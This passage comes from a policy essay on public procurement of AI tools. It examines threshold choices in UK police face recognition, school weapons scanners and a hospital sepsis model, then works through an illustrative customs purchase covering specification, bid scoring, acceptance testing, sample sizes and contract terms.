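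Outsiders can't easily check that decision, because the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's summary states that the software returned the true match in over 99 per cent of searches at the operational setting. On the laboratory's figures, that implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The false alarm rate for Black women is about 10 per cent at 0.80 and rises steeply as the threshold falls. The summary describes the problem only as "a limited set of circumstances" in which the software is more likely to include some groups incorrectly.

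### Officers as the safeguard

The police and the Home Office argue that trained people catch the false matches. The software makes no decisions, two people look at each potential match, and officers must find other evidence before they act. After the laboratory reported its findings, the police reissued their guidance and training to remind users of these rules.

The inspectorate found that officers didn't always follow them. According to Biometric Update, investigators sometimes acted on a potential match without corroborating it. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, published at the same time, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. About a third did not know that a match doesn't meet the legal standard for evidence of identification. The survey reached only 13 per cent of eligible users, and those who replied may have been more interested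 in the subject than the rest.

Supervision was weak too. Police forces in England and Wales must audit 1 per cent of records, and LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports NPCC figures on how well they complied. Two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more than required. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent in no return or an incomplete one. Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which over-reliance on the software led to inappropriate action.

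Even a careful operator can only partly make up for a loose match threshold. Face recognition software returns faces because they resemble the one in the picture, so the false matches the operator sees are the hardest to reject. It would help the operator to know how often the software returns the wrong person at that threshold for the demographic group in question, and the buyer has that figure.

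HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the tool valuable and proportionate when police use it appropriately, and notes that it spares people from having their images circulated in media appeals. But Biometric Update quotes the report as saying that forces "couldn’t clearly show performance improvements" from it. Without such evidence, it is hard to tell whether the loss of leads in 2024 harmed investigations as much as the forces claimed.

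### Who knew, and who answered for the bias

The Home Office bought the software, the NPCC set the threshold for every force, and the forces acted on the results. A person who becomes a suspect through a false match would have to work out which of the three to complain to, and may never learn that a face search was involved.

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had mentioned the bias earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee forces locally, said that police had introduced the tool without adequate safeguards (APCC, 2025).

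South Wales Police lost the *Bridges* case because it had not tried to find out whether its software was biased. The national bodies found that theirs was, then returned to the setting that produced the bias. *Bridges* did not decide whether a public body can satisfy its equality duty by measuring a bias, weighing it against lost leads and accepting it. The NPCC has since updated its equality assessments, but documenting the decision does not make it a good one.

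The Home Office's main response was to buy different software. It chose an Idemia algorithm in an open competition and says it judged bidders partly on how well their algorithms performed in its own test environment, which is better evidence than a vendor's claims. The laboratory's tests showed that Idemia's tool made no errors on good photos across a range of thresholds, so police can choose a setting in that range without giving up leads to reduce bias.

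In December 2025 the government expected to test the replacement operationally early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it would be in service that year. By November 2026 the government planned to make it available in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The inspectorate wants the new national system running by December 2027, more than three years after the police chiefs learned of the bias.

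A newer version of the existing software might have helped sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9 per cent in a 2018 update to 0.5 per cent in a version Cognitec submitted for testing in 2024. These figures come from a different test, so they can't show how a newer version would have performed on British custody photos, but they suggest that a buyer should have the right to updates and the duty to test them.

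### Live face recognition

Officers using live systems may stop someone within moments of an alert. POST counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using them in March 2026. Each force chooses its own threshold for these systems.

The Metropolitan Police used the default setting of NEC's software, 0.6, according to ID Tech Wire's coverage of the 2023 test. Mansfield tested that value and found no statistically significant difference between groups. At 0.58 and 0.56, however, false alarms increased and a significant imbalance between groups appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. A supervisor who lowered the setting by a few hundredths to get more alerts could have left the range that the test supported.

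The force reportedly now uses a threshold of 0.64. South Wales Police is said to use the same threshold unless officers fully justify a different one in their rationale. This rule lets officers respond to unusual situations but leaves a record of who changed the setting and why. It would be stronger if the rationale had to cite error rates at the new threshold, because "operational need" could justify almost any value.

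Essex Police reportedly used a setting of 55 on Corsight's scale, which can't be compared with NEC's. The National Physical Laboratory found no significant differences between groups at that setting, but the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex paused its deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. Both findings may be right, because local cameras, crowds and watchlists differ from those in the test. Among these police cases, Essex is the clearest example of a user pausing a tool because of its own doubts.

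An error can be unpleasant for the person identified even when officers are there to check the match and correct it. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says the Metropolitan Police detained him for 30 minutes after its cameras wrongly identified him, until he proved who he was. He took the force to court.

Benefits are as hard to measure as harms. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with live face recognition in the year to September 2025, but the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from the technology. The arrest total also doesn't show how many arrests the force would have made without the technology, or how many it would have missed at a stricter threshold.

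In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026), the government announced a new law and an independent watchdog. Biometric Update reports that the watchdog would be able to pause deployments, and that forces would have to show evidence from independent testing that their software doesn't discriminate by age, sex or race. The value of that evidence will depend on whether it covers the threshold and watchlist in use, since Cognitec's software would pass a test for false matches at a threshold of 0.90 but fail it badly at 0.75.

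### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies sells the Express, a walk-through scanner for schools, stadiums and hospitals. Its sensors detect the objects people carry, and its software flags possible weapons and marks where a guard should search. The company's marketing promised that the scanner would find weapons while ignoring phones and keys, so visitors could walk straight in. Customers can change the scanner's sensitivity, and a higher setting makes it flag more objects, both dangerous and harmless.

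In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Evolv in federal court, alleging that it made deceptive claims about its scanners. The complaint describes how a student carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner in October 2022 and stabbed another student. Officials then raised the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent.

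If that figure means that half of the pupils without weapons set off an alarm, a school of 1,000 would have about 500 needless searches every morning. At 30 seconds each, they would take more than four hours of staff time. A school could hardly sustain this, and guards who find laptops all morning will tend to search less carefully. So although the system offered stricter settings, the school could not use them without giving up the quick entry it had paid for.

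The details match an attack at a high school in Utica, New York. James Clayton's BBC article *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* (2023) reported that the district had paid $3.7 million for scanners in 13 schools. After the attack, the district replaced the high school's scanners with metal detectors. If it had tested the scanners before buying them, using knives and ordinary school bags at several sensitivity settings, it could have found the same trade-off without an injury.

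Results also vary by location. New York City's police tried Evolv scanners in the subway in the summer of 2024 and reported 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or 4 per cent, along with 12 knives and no guns. Subway passengers carry different things from pupils with laptops and ring binders. To use a false alarm rate from another site, a buyer needs to know the sensitivity setting and what people were carrying. The subway figures also don't include any weapons the scanners missed.

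Evolv settled with the FTC without admitting the allegations. The order forbids it to misrepresent how well its products detect weapons, ignore harmless items or compare with metal detectors. It also required the company to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv said the case concerned its past marketing, not the effectiveness of its technology. The order sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't specify which setting schools should use.

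Schools have continued to buy Evolv's scanners. Nashville's school district brought them into Antioch High School in 2025, after a student shot and killed another student there. The FTC held Evolv responsible for its claims, and districts can now hold the company to more careful advertising. Schools remain responsible for choosing the scanners' settings, even though they had the least evidence about them, and they still have to find out for themselves what each setting misses.

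### A sepsis alert in hospitals

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat when doctors notice it early. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, supplies a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals choose the score at which staff receive an alert, and Epic recommended a score between 5 and 8.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used a threshold of 6, which the hospital's operations committee had selected.

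| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Stays flagged | 6,971 (18%) |
| Detection rate | 33% |
| Stays with sepsis that the model missed | 1,709 |
| Share of flagged stays with sepsis | 12% |

The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83. The hospital could have lowered the threshold to catch more cases, but the model was already flagging nearly one in five hospital stays. Because it ranked patients so poorly, no threshold could have caught most cases while keeping alerts infrequent.

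Many of the detected patients were already receiving treatment. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays. This figure is more useful to a buyer than the detection rate, because an alert changes little if doctors are already treating the patient.

Epic objected that the researchers had not done the analysis and tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, though the committee had chosen a value inside the recommended range. The objection may be fair, but it shifts responsibility to the buyer. If the published performance depends on local tuning, the buyer needs to know how much work that takes, who will do it, and what results to expect without it.

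Keeping the alert threshold the same did not keep the workload steady at 24 US hospitals early in the Covid pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the daily number of alerts rose by 43 per cent in the first weeks, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Covid patients had many of the signs the model used, and some of them did become septic, so the extra alerts were not necessarily all wrong.

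Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how clinicians noticed the spurious alerts and a committee responsible for the hospital's AI tools had the authority to withdraw the model. The school in Utica and the police forces had no obvious equivalent to this committee, which was separate from the vendor, heard from users and could stop the tool.

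Epic revised the model in 2022. Casey Ross reported in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that the company changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before use. The second change matters because when an antibiotic order triggers an alert, the doctor already suspects the problem.

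In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured how the accuracy of the first version of Epic's sepsis model depended on which scores they counted. The AUC was 0.62 when they included scores up to the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, about the same as guessing, when they included only scores from before doctors recognised the illness. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer and colleagues, 2024) reported a detection rate of 14.7 per cent and a false alarm rate of 4.7 per cent.

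*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department Setting* (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with more favourable results. Doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts for about half of 598 emergency patients. The typical patient received antibiotics after 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the other group. A model with a poor detection rate can still be useful, then, if the right person sees the alert and acts on it. The trial took place in one hospital system, which had built a procedure around the alerts.

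Local training should make the revised model fit each hospital better, but it also leaves hospitals using slightly different models. A good result at a hospital in Ohio is then weaker evidence that the model will work at one in Texas, and each hospital takes on testing that the vendor could previously have done once for all of them. A small hospital without a data team may end up with an adjustable tool that nobody there can evaluate.

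### What the records leave out

Biometric Update reports that the police inspectorate "couldn’t establish with certainty" whether the bias in the database's algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. According to NPCC documents from November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches, but a force can report one only if it recognises the mistake and traces it back to a search. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites a man held for nine hours and a roofer taken to court as examples of wrongful arrests linked to face recognition. It also says the inspectorate found that forces were not recording how they used the technology.

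To tell whether the threshold contributed to a mistaken arrest, investigators need the match score and the threshold in force that day, not just a record of the arrest. Suppose a search at a threshold of 0.75 returns an innocent man with a score of 0.77, and officers arrest him. He would not have been on the list at 0.80, so the setting contributed to the arrest. If his score was 0.82, raising the threshold to 0.80 would not have protected him. A single case can't establish that bias played a part, because false matches happen in every group. Showing bias requires comparing false match rates between groups over many searches, including the thousands in which the operator rejected every face.

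Missed targets are still harder to count. A hospital can check its records for patients who developed sepsis without an alert, which is how Wong, Otles and colleagues found 1,709 of them. A school learns about a missed knife only if someone uses it, finds it or reports it. Police who lower the threshold and solve a case can cite that success, but when a case stays unsolved, they can't tell from it whether a different setting would have found the offender.

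These cases became public because journalists obtained documents, a student was stabbed, or researchers worked at a hospital that let them publish. A buyer can't use them to estimate how often a changed setting causes harm, since a police force or hospital that tests its settings and gets them right attracts no attention.

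## A purchasing procedure built on this evidence

A buyer has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract, so it should decide what to test, and how, before inviting bids. The procedure below covers a purchase by the customs service, from specification to contract. The customs figures are invented, but the sample-size arithmetic applies to any buyer.

### Writing the specification

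Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) say in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that public buyers should specify which aspects of a system's behaviour need explaining, to whom and at what stage. The customs service should also state what each reader will do with the explanation, because the intended use determines how to test it.

| Reader | Action | Explanation required | How the service will check it |
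|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Choose which papers to check | The three fields that most raised the score | Neutralise each field and compare the falls in the score |
| Supervisor | Find out why alerts rose or fell | Monthly counts by main field, threshold and model version | Recount them from the logs |
| Shipper | Correct a wrong entry | The data held on the shipment, and the office that reviews complaints | Put known errors in ten test shipments and see whether the letters reveal them |
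| Auditor | Reconstruct an old alert | The inputs, score, version, settings and explanation from that day | Rerun 50 logged alerts |

The table doesn't name SHAP or any other explanation method, so a vendor with a readable points card can bid too. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Requirements specification*, written for hospitals and other health services, warns that overly specific requirements may limit the range of solutions. It recommends that users define the functional requirements, such as how the system presents its output. For the first row, that means asking officers what they can check in a minute.

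The specification also sets limits on each setting:

| Setting | Permitted range | Who decides | Evidence needed for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 55 to 70 | Port supervisor and a risk analyst | Error rates at the new value, by district |
| Watchlist | Up to 2,000 names | Two intelligence officers | The source of each name, and the alerts it would have raised last month |
| Language model's instructions | The wording tested at acceptance | Customs administrator and a risk analyst | A rerun of the fixed test cases |
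| Weights and model version | Locked after acceptance | Head of risk analysis and a port supervisor | A new acceptance test |

The threshold range stops at 55 because officers would already receive about 5,000 alerts a month at that value. If the tool counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, the vendor's conformity assessment should cover the same ranges.

### Scoring the bids

Abbasi and colleagues sort procurement clauses into mandatory requirements, evaluation criteria and acceptance conditions. Buyers should make anything they need for testing mandatory, because otherwise a vendor could refuse it and win on price. The customs service rejects any bid that fails one of these conditions:

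- **Test access.** The service gets a working copy or a test account that returns scores and explanations for as many queries as it likes, at a named version and with the settings open to it.
- **Logs.** The tool records the inputs, score, explanation, version and all settings for each case, and the service can export and keep these records.
- **Notice of changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, the instructions or the explanation method, and lets the service test the new version during that time.
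- **Shared results.** The service may show its test results to other public buyers.

Vendors earn no points for documents alone. Kuehnert and colleagues found that a vendor can complete a disclosure form without giving any usable test results. Buying for Victoria, the Australian state's purchasing guidance, also warns that suppliers can use AI to produce realistic but false certificates of compliance. It advises buyers to check suspect certificates with the organisation that supposedly issued them.

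The service then tests the remaining bidders' tools on its own cases. It scores price separately and divides 100 points for quality as follows:

| Quality | Points | How the service awards them | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate | 40 | In proportion to the best bid | 40 (62%) | 39 (60%) |
| Gap in false alarm rates between districts | 15 | From 15 for no gap to 0 for 3 percentage points | 12 (0.6) | 12 (0.6) |
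| Faithfulness of the reasons | 20 | From 0 at 90% of test alerts or below to 20 at 100% | 0 (71%) | 16 (98%) |
| Officers' use of the reasons | 10 | By the wrong recommendations they overrule in a one-day trial; 0 if faithfulness earns 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Evidence on settings | 15 | 5 for each of three settings with error rates across its range | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 62 | 83 |

Bidder A's tool writes a fluent paragraph about each alert, while Bidder B sells a points card. In a demonstration, officers rate A's paragraphs 4.5 out of 5 and B's card 3. A's paragraphs name the field with the largest effect in only 71 per cent of test alerts, so A gets none of the 30 points for explanations. If the service had awarded those points by the officers' ratings, A would have won by 89 points to 79. If A still wins on price, the service should have the paragraphs switched off.

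Abbasi and colleagues include the usability of explanations as an evaluation criterion but no test of whether the explanations are true. A buyer who used only that criterion could easily choose A for its explanatory paragraphs.

The weights are a matter of judgment, and the service should test them against its own costs before publishing them. A detection rate of 62 per cent instead of 60 means two more finds a month, worth €60,000 if a miss costs €30,000. A service that would not give up that amount for explanations that accurately reflect how the tool reaches its decisions should move points from explanations to detection. In this example, the difference in detection rates comes from only 100 contraband shipments and could easily be chance.

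### Building the acceptance test

The acceptance test needs local cases that the vendor has never seen. The service can reserve these cases before it invites bids, choosing shipments that arrived after the vendor last trained its model. It gives the vendor the data format but not the cases or the inspection results.

The customs service sets aside 100 shipments in which officers found contraband and 10,000 that it treats as harmless, though it never opened most of those. At the port's base rate, about 10 of the 10,000 hold contraband, too few to distort the false alarm rate much. The 100 known targets are a bigger problem because the old screening process picked out most of them, so the tool may do better on them than on shipments that nobody suspected. The service should report results separately for contraband found through random inspections or tip-offs.

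Testing several thresholds takes hardly any extra work, because moving the threshold doesn't change the scores. The service scores all 10,100 shipments once and counts the alerts at each value:

| Threshold | Contraband flagged, of 100 | 95% interval | Harmless flagged, of 10,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 80 | 71–87% | 500 | 4.6–5.4% |
| 60 | 74 | 65–82% | 310 | 2.8–3.5% |
| 65 | 67 | 57–75% | 180 | 1.6–2.1% |
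| 70 | 60 | 50–69% | 100 | 0.8–1.2% |

Each version of the weights, watchlist or instructions requires a new run. Since nobody can test every combination, the service should at least test the extreme settings together, such as a threshold of 55 with a full watchlist, which should produce the most alerts.

The explanation tests must also cover the whole range. A shipment that scores 57 raises an alert only when the threshold is low, so a sample of alerts taken at a threshold of 70 would miss it. The service tests 300 alerts, 75 from each of the score bands starting at 55, 60, 65 and 70. It checks every counterfactual at the threshold the screen will use.

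### How many cases are enough

If a tool fails in a share f of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 cases, f is about 1 per cent, so a vendor whose explanations pass all 300 checks could still give up to about 10 false explanations in every 1,000 alerts. The service would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent. A perfect result in a single band of 75 alerts still allows a failure rate of nearly 4 per cent.

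The cases have to be independent. If the 300 alerts come from 30 shippers who each sent ten almost identical consignments, the service has in effect tested 30 cases, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. Taking one alert per shipper avoids this.

A detection rate needs an interval on both sides. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of targets and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the Wilson interval is

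[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a tool detects 80 of 100 targets in a test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 71 to 87 per cent. Suppose the specification requires a detection rate of at least 75 per cent at a threshold of 55. A tool that detected 80 per cent of targets in the test could still have a true rate of 72 per cent, which is below the requirement.

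The buyer has to decide in advance who bears this uncertainty. If any measured rate of 75 per cent or more passes, a tool with a true rate of 70 per cent will pass about one time in six. If the whole interval has to lie above 75 per cent, the tool needs 84 detections, and a tool with a true rate of 80 per cent will pass only about one time in five. Testing on more targets reduces both risks. With 320 detections in 400 targets, the interval is 76 to 84 per cent and the tool passes under either rule. If the service can't find 400 targets, it could accept the tool provisionally and hold back part of the payment until inspections have produced more targets.

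### A pilot with seeded errors

After the tests of the tool itself, the pilot measures how the service's own officers use it on old files. Some of these files are seeded errors, in which the organisers know that the tool's recommendation is wrong.

Twenty officers each review 120 files from other ports, with the inspection results removed. The tool is right about 100 of them and wrong about 20, with ten false alarms and ten contraband shipments that it failed to flag. Each officer sees the tool's explanation for half of the files, including half of the errors, and each file appears with its explanation for half of the officers. The officers know that some recommendations are wrong but not how many.

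Every seeded error should contain something an officer could notice, such as a mistyped postcode or an invoice that accounts for the odd route. Otherwise officers could catch the error only by luck, and the pilot would make both the officers and the explanations look worse than they are.

This design produces 400 decisions on wrong recommendations, 200 with explanations and 200 without. If officers overrule 60 per cent of the errors without explanations and 45 per cent with them, about 175 independent decisions in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Decisions by the same officer, or about the same file, are not fully independent, so the number needed is somewhat higher. The pilot could easily miss a difference of 5 percentage points.

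Most real alerts are false, so officers may handle them differently from the prepared files. In the second part of the pilot, the officers divide one past month's 1,059 alerts among themselves, about 53 each. The service counts how many of the 60 contraband shipments they would have released and how many of the 999 harmless ones they would have opened. It can repeat this with a sample of alerts at 55 to see whether the heavier workload makes officers less careful.

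The service should set the pass mark before the pilot starts. One reasonable rule is that officers must overrule at least as many wrong recommendations when they see explanations as when they don't. If they overrule fewer, the service can still buy the scoring tool, but it should pay nothing for the explanations and hide them from officers until a revised screen passes.

### What the contract should contain

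Audit rights should cover the model version in use, the logs and the explanation software, and should extend to experts the service appoints. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a useful starting point for terms on logs. They require the supplier to keep the logs it controls for the length of the contract and then hand them over, but real-time access is optional. A service that wants to investigate an alert the next morning should include that option.

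After any update, the service repeats the acceptance test before officers see the new version. The vendor pays for the retest if it chose to make the update. The contract should let the service refuse an update and keep the accepted version for a fixed period, such as a year. *Buying for Victoria* recommends terms that prevent suppliers from introducing new AI without the buyer's approval and give the buyer a way to disable it. These terms matter when a vendor adds a note-writing feature but leaves the scoring model unchanged.

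A settings register records every change, including those the vendor makes:

| Date and time | Change | Author and approver | Reason | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:10 | Threshold from 70 to 65 | Port supervisor; risk analyst | Report of a new smuggling route | Acceptance test: detection 67%, false alarms 1.8% | 17 March |
| 17 March, 08:40 | Threshold from 65 to 70 | Port supervisor; risk analyst | No finds on the route | Inspection results for two weeks | None |
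| 2 April, 14:25 | Addition of "be brief" to the instructions | Customs administrator; refused by risk analyst | Officers wanted shorter notes | 41 of 500 test cases lost the recommendation line | None |

The software should fill in the first two columns automatically and block any change that lacks a second approval. Requiring evidence as well as a reason goes further than South Wales Police's reported rule on thresholds. The review date keeps people from forgetting a temporary setting and leaving it in place permanently.

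Two-person approval causes delay, and a second person may not be available at night. The customs service can therefore let a supervisor act alone, but only to return the tool to its last tested state. That state includes the model version, threshold, weights, watchlist, instructions and the baseline used for explanations, because restoring only the threshold would leave the other changes in place. ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria for AI, calls this state "Last Known Good" in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* and recommends that vendors test the return to it. The customs service should also rehearse the return once before it accepts the tool. If the tool depends on a language model that another company has withdrawn, the old version may no longer be available, so officers also need a manual procedure.

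A warranty should name the settings it covers. The vendor could promise that version 4.2, at thresholds from 55 to 70 and with up to 2,000 names on the watchlist, will perform as well on the stored test cases as it did at acceptance. If it doesn't, the software has changed, and the vendor can fairly be held liable. If the tool does worse on new shipments but not on the stored cases, the shipments have probably changed. That should trigger a retest and a right to end the contract, but a vendor has good reason to refuse to pay damages. The warranty wouldn't cover a threshold of 50, which is another reason for the software to enforce the range.

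### How the published guidance compares

Several organisations have published advice on buying AI, most of it voluntary. They ask for evidence of performance far more often than for evidence that explanations are true.

The Australian Government's July 2026 guide, *Questions to ask AI suppliers*, tells buyers to look for "Evidence of testing, not just assurances" when they ask about performance. On explainability, it tells them to look only for clear documentation of limitations and "a practical explanation" rather than a "trust us" response, so Bidder A's fluent paragraphs would satisfy it.

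The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, which Australian agencies can use, has the same imbalance. Its clauses on acceptance testing, further testing of AI systems and auditing the seller's AI records are optional, while those on explainability and logging are not. An agency that left out the optional clauses would still be promised explanations but would have no testing or audit clauses to help check them. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* advises agencies to specify the testing method, duration and approval process, and how the seller will meet explainability standards, for example through regular reports. Those reports would again be the seller's own account.

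The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide*, a contract checklist from a US policy organisation, is stronger on updates. For every system, it requires notice of changes, re-validation after updates and a right to refuse updates that change the level of risk. But it includes independent validation, success criteria for a pilot and audit rights for outside experts only in its second level, for "substantial-risk" systems, so an agency that underrated its tool's risk would rely mainly on the vendor's documents. The checklist also requires complex systems to be able to produce explanations for individual cases, but neither level includes a test of those explanations.

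The Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* (2025) draws on more than 50 practitioners and experts, and much of it consists of questions for the buyer's own staff. One question in *Key questions to ask* is how the department using the tool will track versions of prompts and model configurations, which is a good reason to start a settings register. *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* recommends terms for returning to an earlier version and explains why accuracy alone can mislead. Its sample criteria for explainability include "algorithmic clarity" and "audit readiness", which a vendor could meet with a well-written description.

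ForHumanity's far more detailed guidance lists 14 characteristics of a vendor's explainability statement, including plain language, simple diagrams, an account of the system's logic and a date stamp. The list does not include comparing the statement with the model's behaviour. For performance, however, the guidance requires a test plan, a completion report and confirmation that the test team was independent.

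Abbasi and colleagues come closer to testing explanations by proposing that representative users try the system in realistic scenarios before deployment. This shows whether officers understand an explanation but not whether it is faithful, so a buyer would also need to run the neutralising test. The proposal is conceptual, and the researchers leave testing it in practice to future work.

The European Commission's clauses require the supplier to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The supplier also carries out its own conformity assessment. An optional clause on individual decisions goes further than anything else in this comparison, requiring the supplier to provide the information needed to explain how the system produced an output, including the source code, and to let affected people verify it. A buyer who gets this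 clause accepted could check explanations properly. The procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, objects that the accompanying commentary does little to show how the clauses work in practice. He makes a related criticism of the Society for Computers and Law's contract clauses, which include an off switch and a return to an earlier version but define most duties by "Good Industry Practice". If vendors in an industry rarely test their explanations, an untested explanation could meet that standard.

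The IEEE standard, 3119-2025, is harder to compare because the 177-page document costs $172. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* describes separate processes for evaluating the vendor and the solution, which is useful because a reputable company can sell an unsuitable tool. The IEEE training course based on the standard includes 26 tools, including risk registers and scoring rubrics for vendors. The public descriptions mention transparency and explainability but no test of whether explanations are faithful.

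| Guidance | Performance | Explanations | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Government | Evidence of testing | Assurance | Asks whether the buyer can test changes first |
| Council on Criminal Justice | Evidence; independent at the second level only | Assurance | Re-validation and a right to refuse |
| Open Contracting Partnership | Depends on the buyer's criteria | Assurance | Vendor's commitments; return to an earlier version |
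| ForHumanity | Evidence from an independent test team | Assurance | Change log; tested return to an earlier version |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Outside the paper's scope | Evidence that users understand them | Approval of updates |
| European Commission | Evidence from the supplier's tests | Assurance, unless the buyer adds the optional clause | Supplier's own new assessment |
| IEEE | Separate evaluation of the solution | No test in the public description | Contract monitoring |

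A buyer can combine the best of these: the Council on Criminal Justice's terms on updates, ForHumanity's independent test team and the European Commission's optional clause. The buyer still has to add the faithfulness test.

### Cost and bargaining power

The procedure is expensive for a small organisation, but the customs service could afford it. At three minutes a file, the two parts of the pilot take about 173 hours. If analysts spend another 200 hours on the tests and staff time costs €60 an hour, the total is about €22,000, which is what 75 needless inspections cost. At a threshold of 70, the tool causes around 1,000 needless inspections a month. Computing time is a minor cost, since neutralising six fields in 300 alerts with 50 replacement values each takes 90,000 queries, less than a month's traffic.

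At the same base rate, a port that handles 1,000 shipments a month receives about one containing contraband. It would need more than eight years to collect 100 targets, even if it found every one. Ports of this size therefore have to pool their cases to measure detection. Each can still measure false alarms locally, because harmless shipments are plentiful. Ten false alarms in 1,000 shipments give an interval of 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, which is narrow enough to notice if a tool behaves very differently at that port.

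The city employees interviewed by Johnson and colleagues wanted someone to vet AI systems for them, for instance through a third-party certification programme. Shared testing would also meet this need. Many British police forces already share the National Physical Laboratory's tests of face recognition software. But a shared result has to include the version and settings tested.

A vendor may also refuse a small buyer's terms. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises buyers to be aware of what vendors can feasibly agree to on transparency and accuracy, since unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. For off-the-shelf products, it suggests comparing the vendor's standard licence with the buyer's requirements to find the gaps. This advice is sensible for terms such as source code, which a small port couldn't use anyway, but it is a poor reason to give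 up test access. Test access takes a vendor little effort to provide, and the port can't verify anything else without it.

Pooled purchasing gives small buyers more influence, because forty small ports are harder for a vendor to ignore than one. *Buying for Victoria* directs agencies to existing whole-of-government arrangements where available, and suggests that agencies with overlapping needs buy together. But a mistake in a joint contract affects all forty ports at once, as happened when one national threshold applied to every police force's face searches. The ports should therefore share the contract and the test cases, but each keep its own thresholds, register and right to stop using the tool.

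### Vendors that tune to the test

Vendors who see the test cases in advance may improve their results without improving the tool. Publishing only the test method does little harm. If a vendor reworks its explanations to name the field that lowers the score most when neutralised, and this holds on shipments the vendor has never seen, the explanations have become more faithful in the way the officer needs.

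Vendors can see a buyer's test cases more easily than buyers may expect. When a tool runs on the vendor's server, each test query gives the vendor a test case, which it could store and train on. The buyer can avoid this by running a copy of the tool on its own machines. If the vendor won't allow that, the buyer should use each test case only once, and the contract should forbid training on test queries.

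Fresh cases can also reveal that a vendor has already tuned its explanations to the old ones. Suppose the customs service adds 200 recent alerts to each retest, and version 4.3 gives faithful reasons for 85 per cent of 200 old alerts but only 72 per cent of the new ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Either the vendor has fitted the explanations to the old cases or the shipments have changed, and running version 4.2 on both sets would help the service tell which. If the older version has the same gap, the new shipments are probably harder to explain. If it does about equally well on both sets, the service should stop relying on the old cases and ask the vendor what it trained on.

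There are fewer fresh contraband cases, no more than 60 a month if officers open every container flagged at 70. The service can reserve half of each month's finds for acceptance tests and major updates. The stored cases remain useful for routine reruns, which check whether the software has changed.
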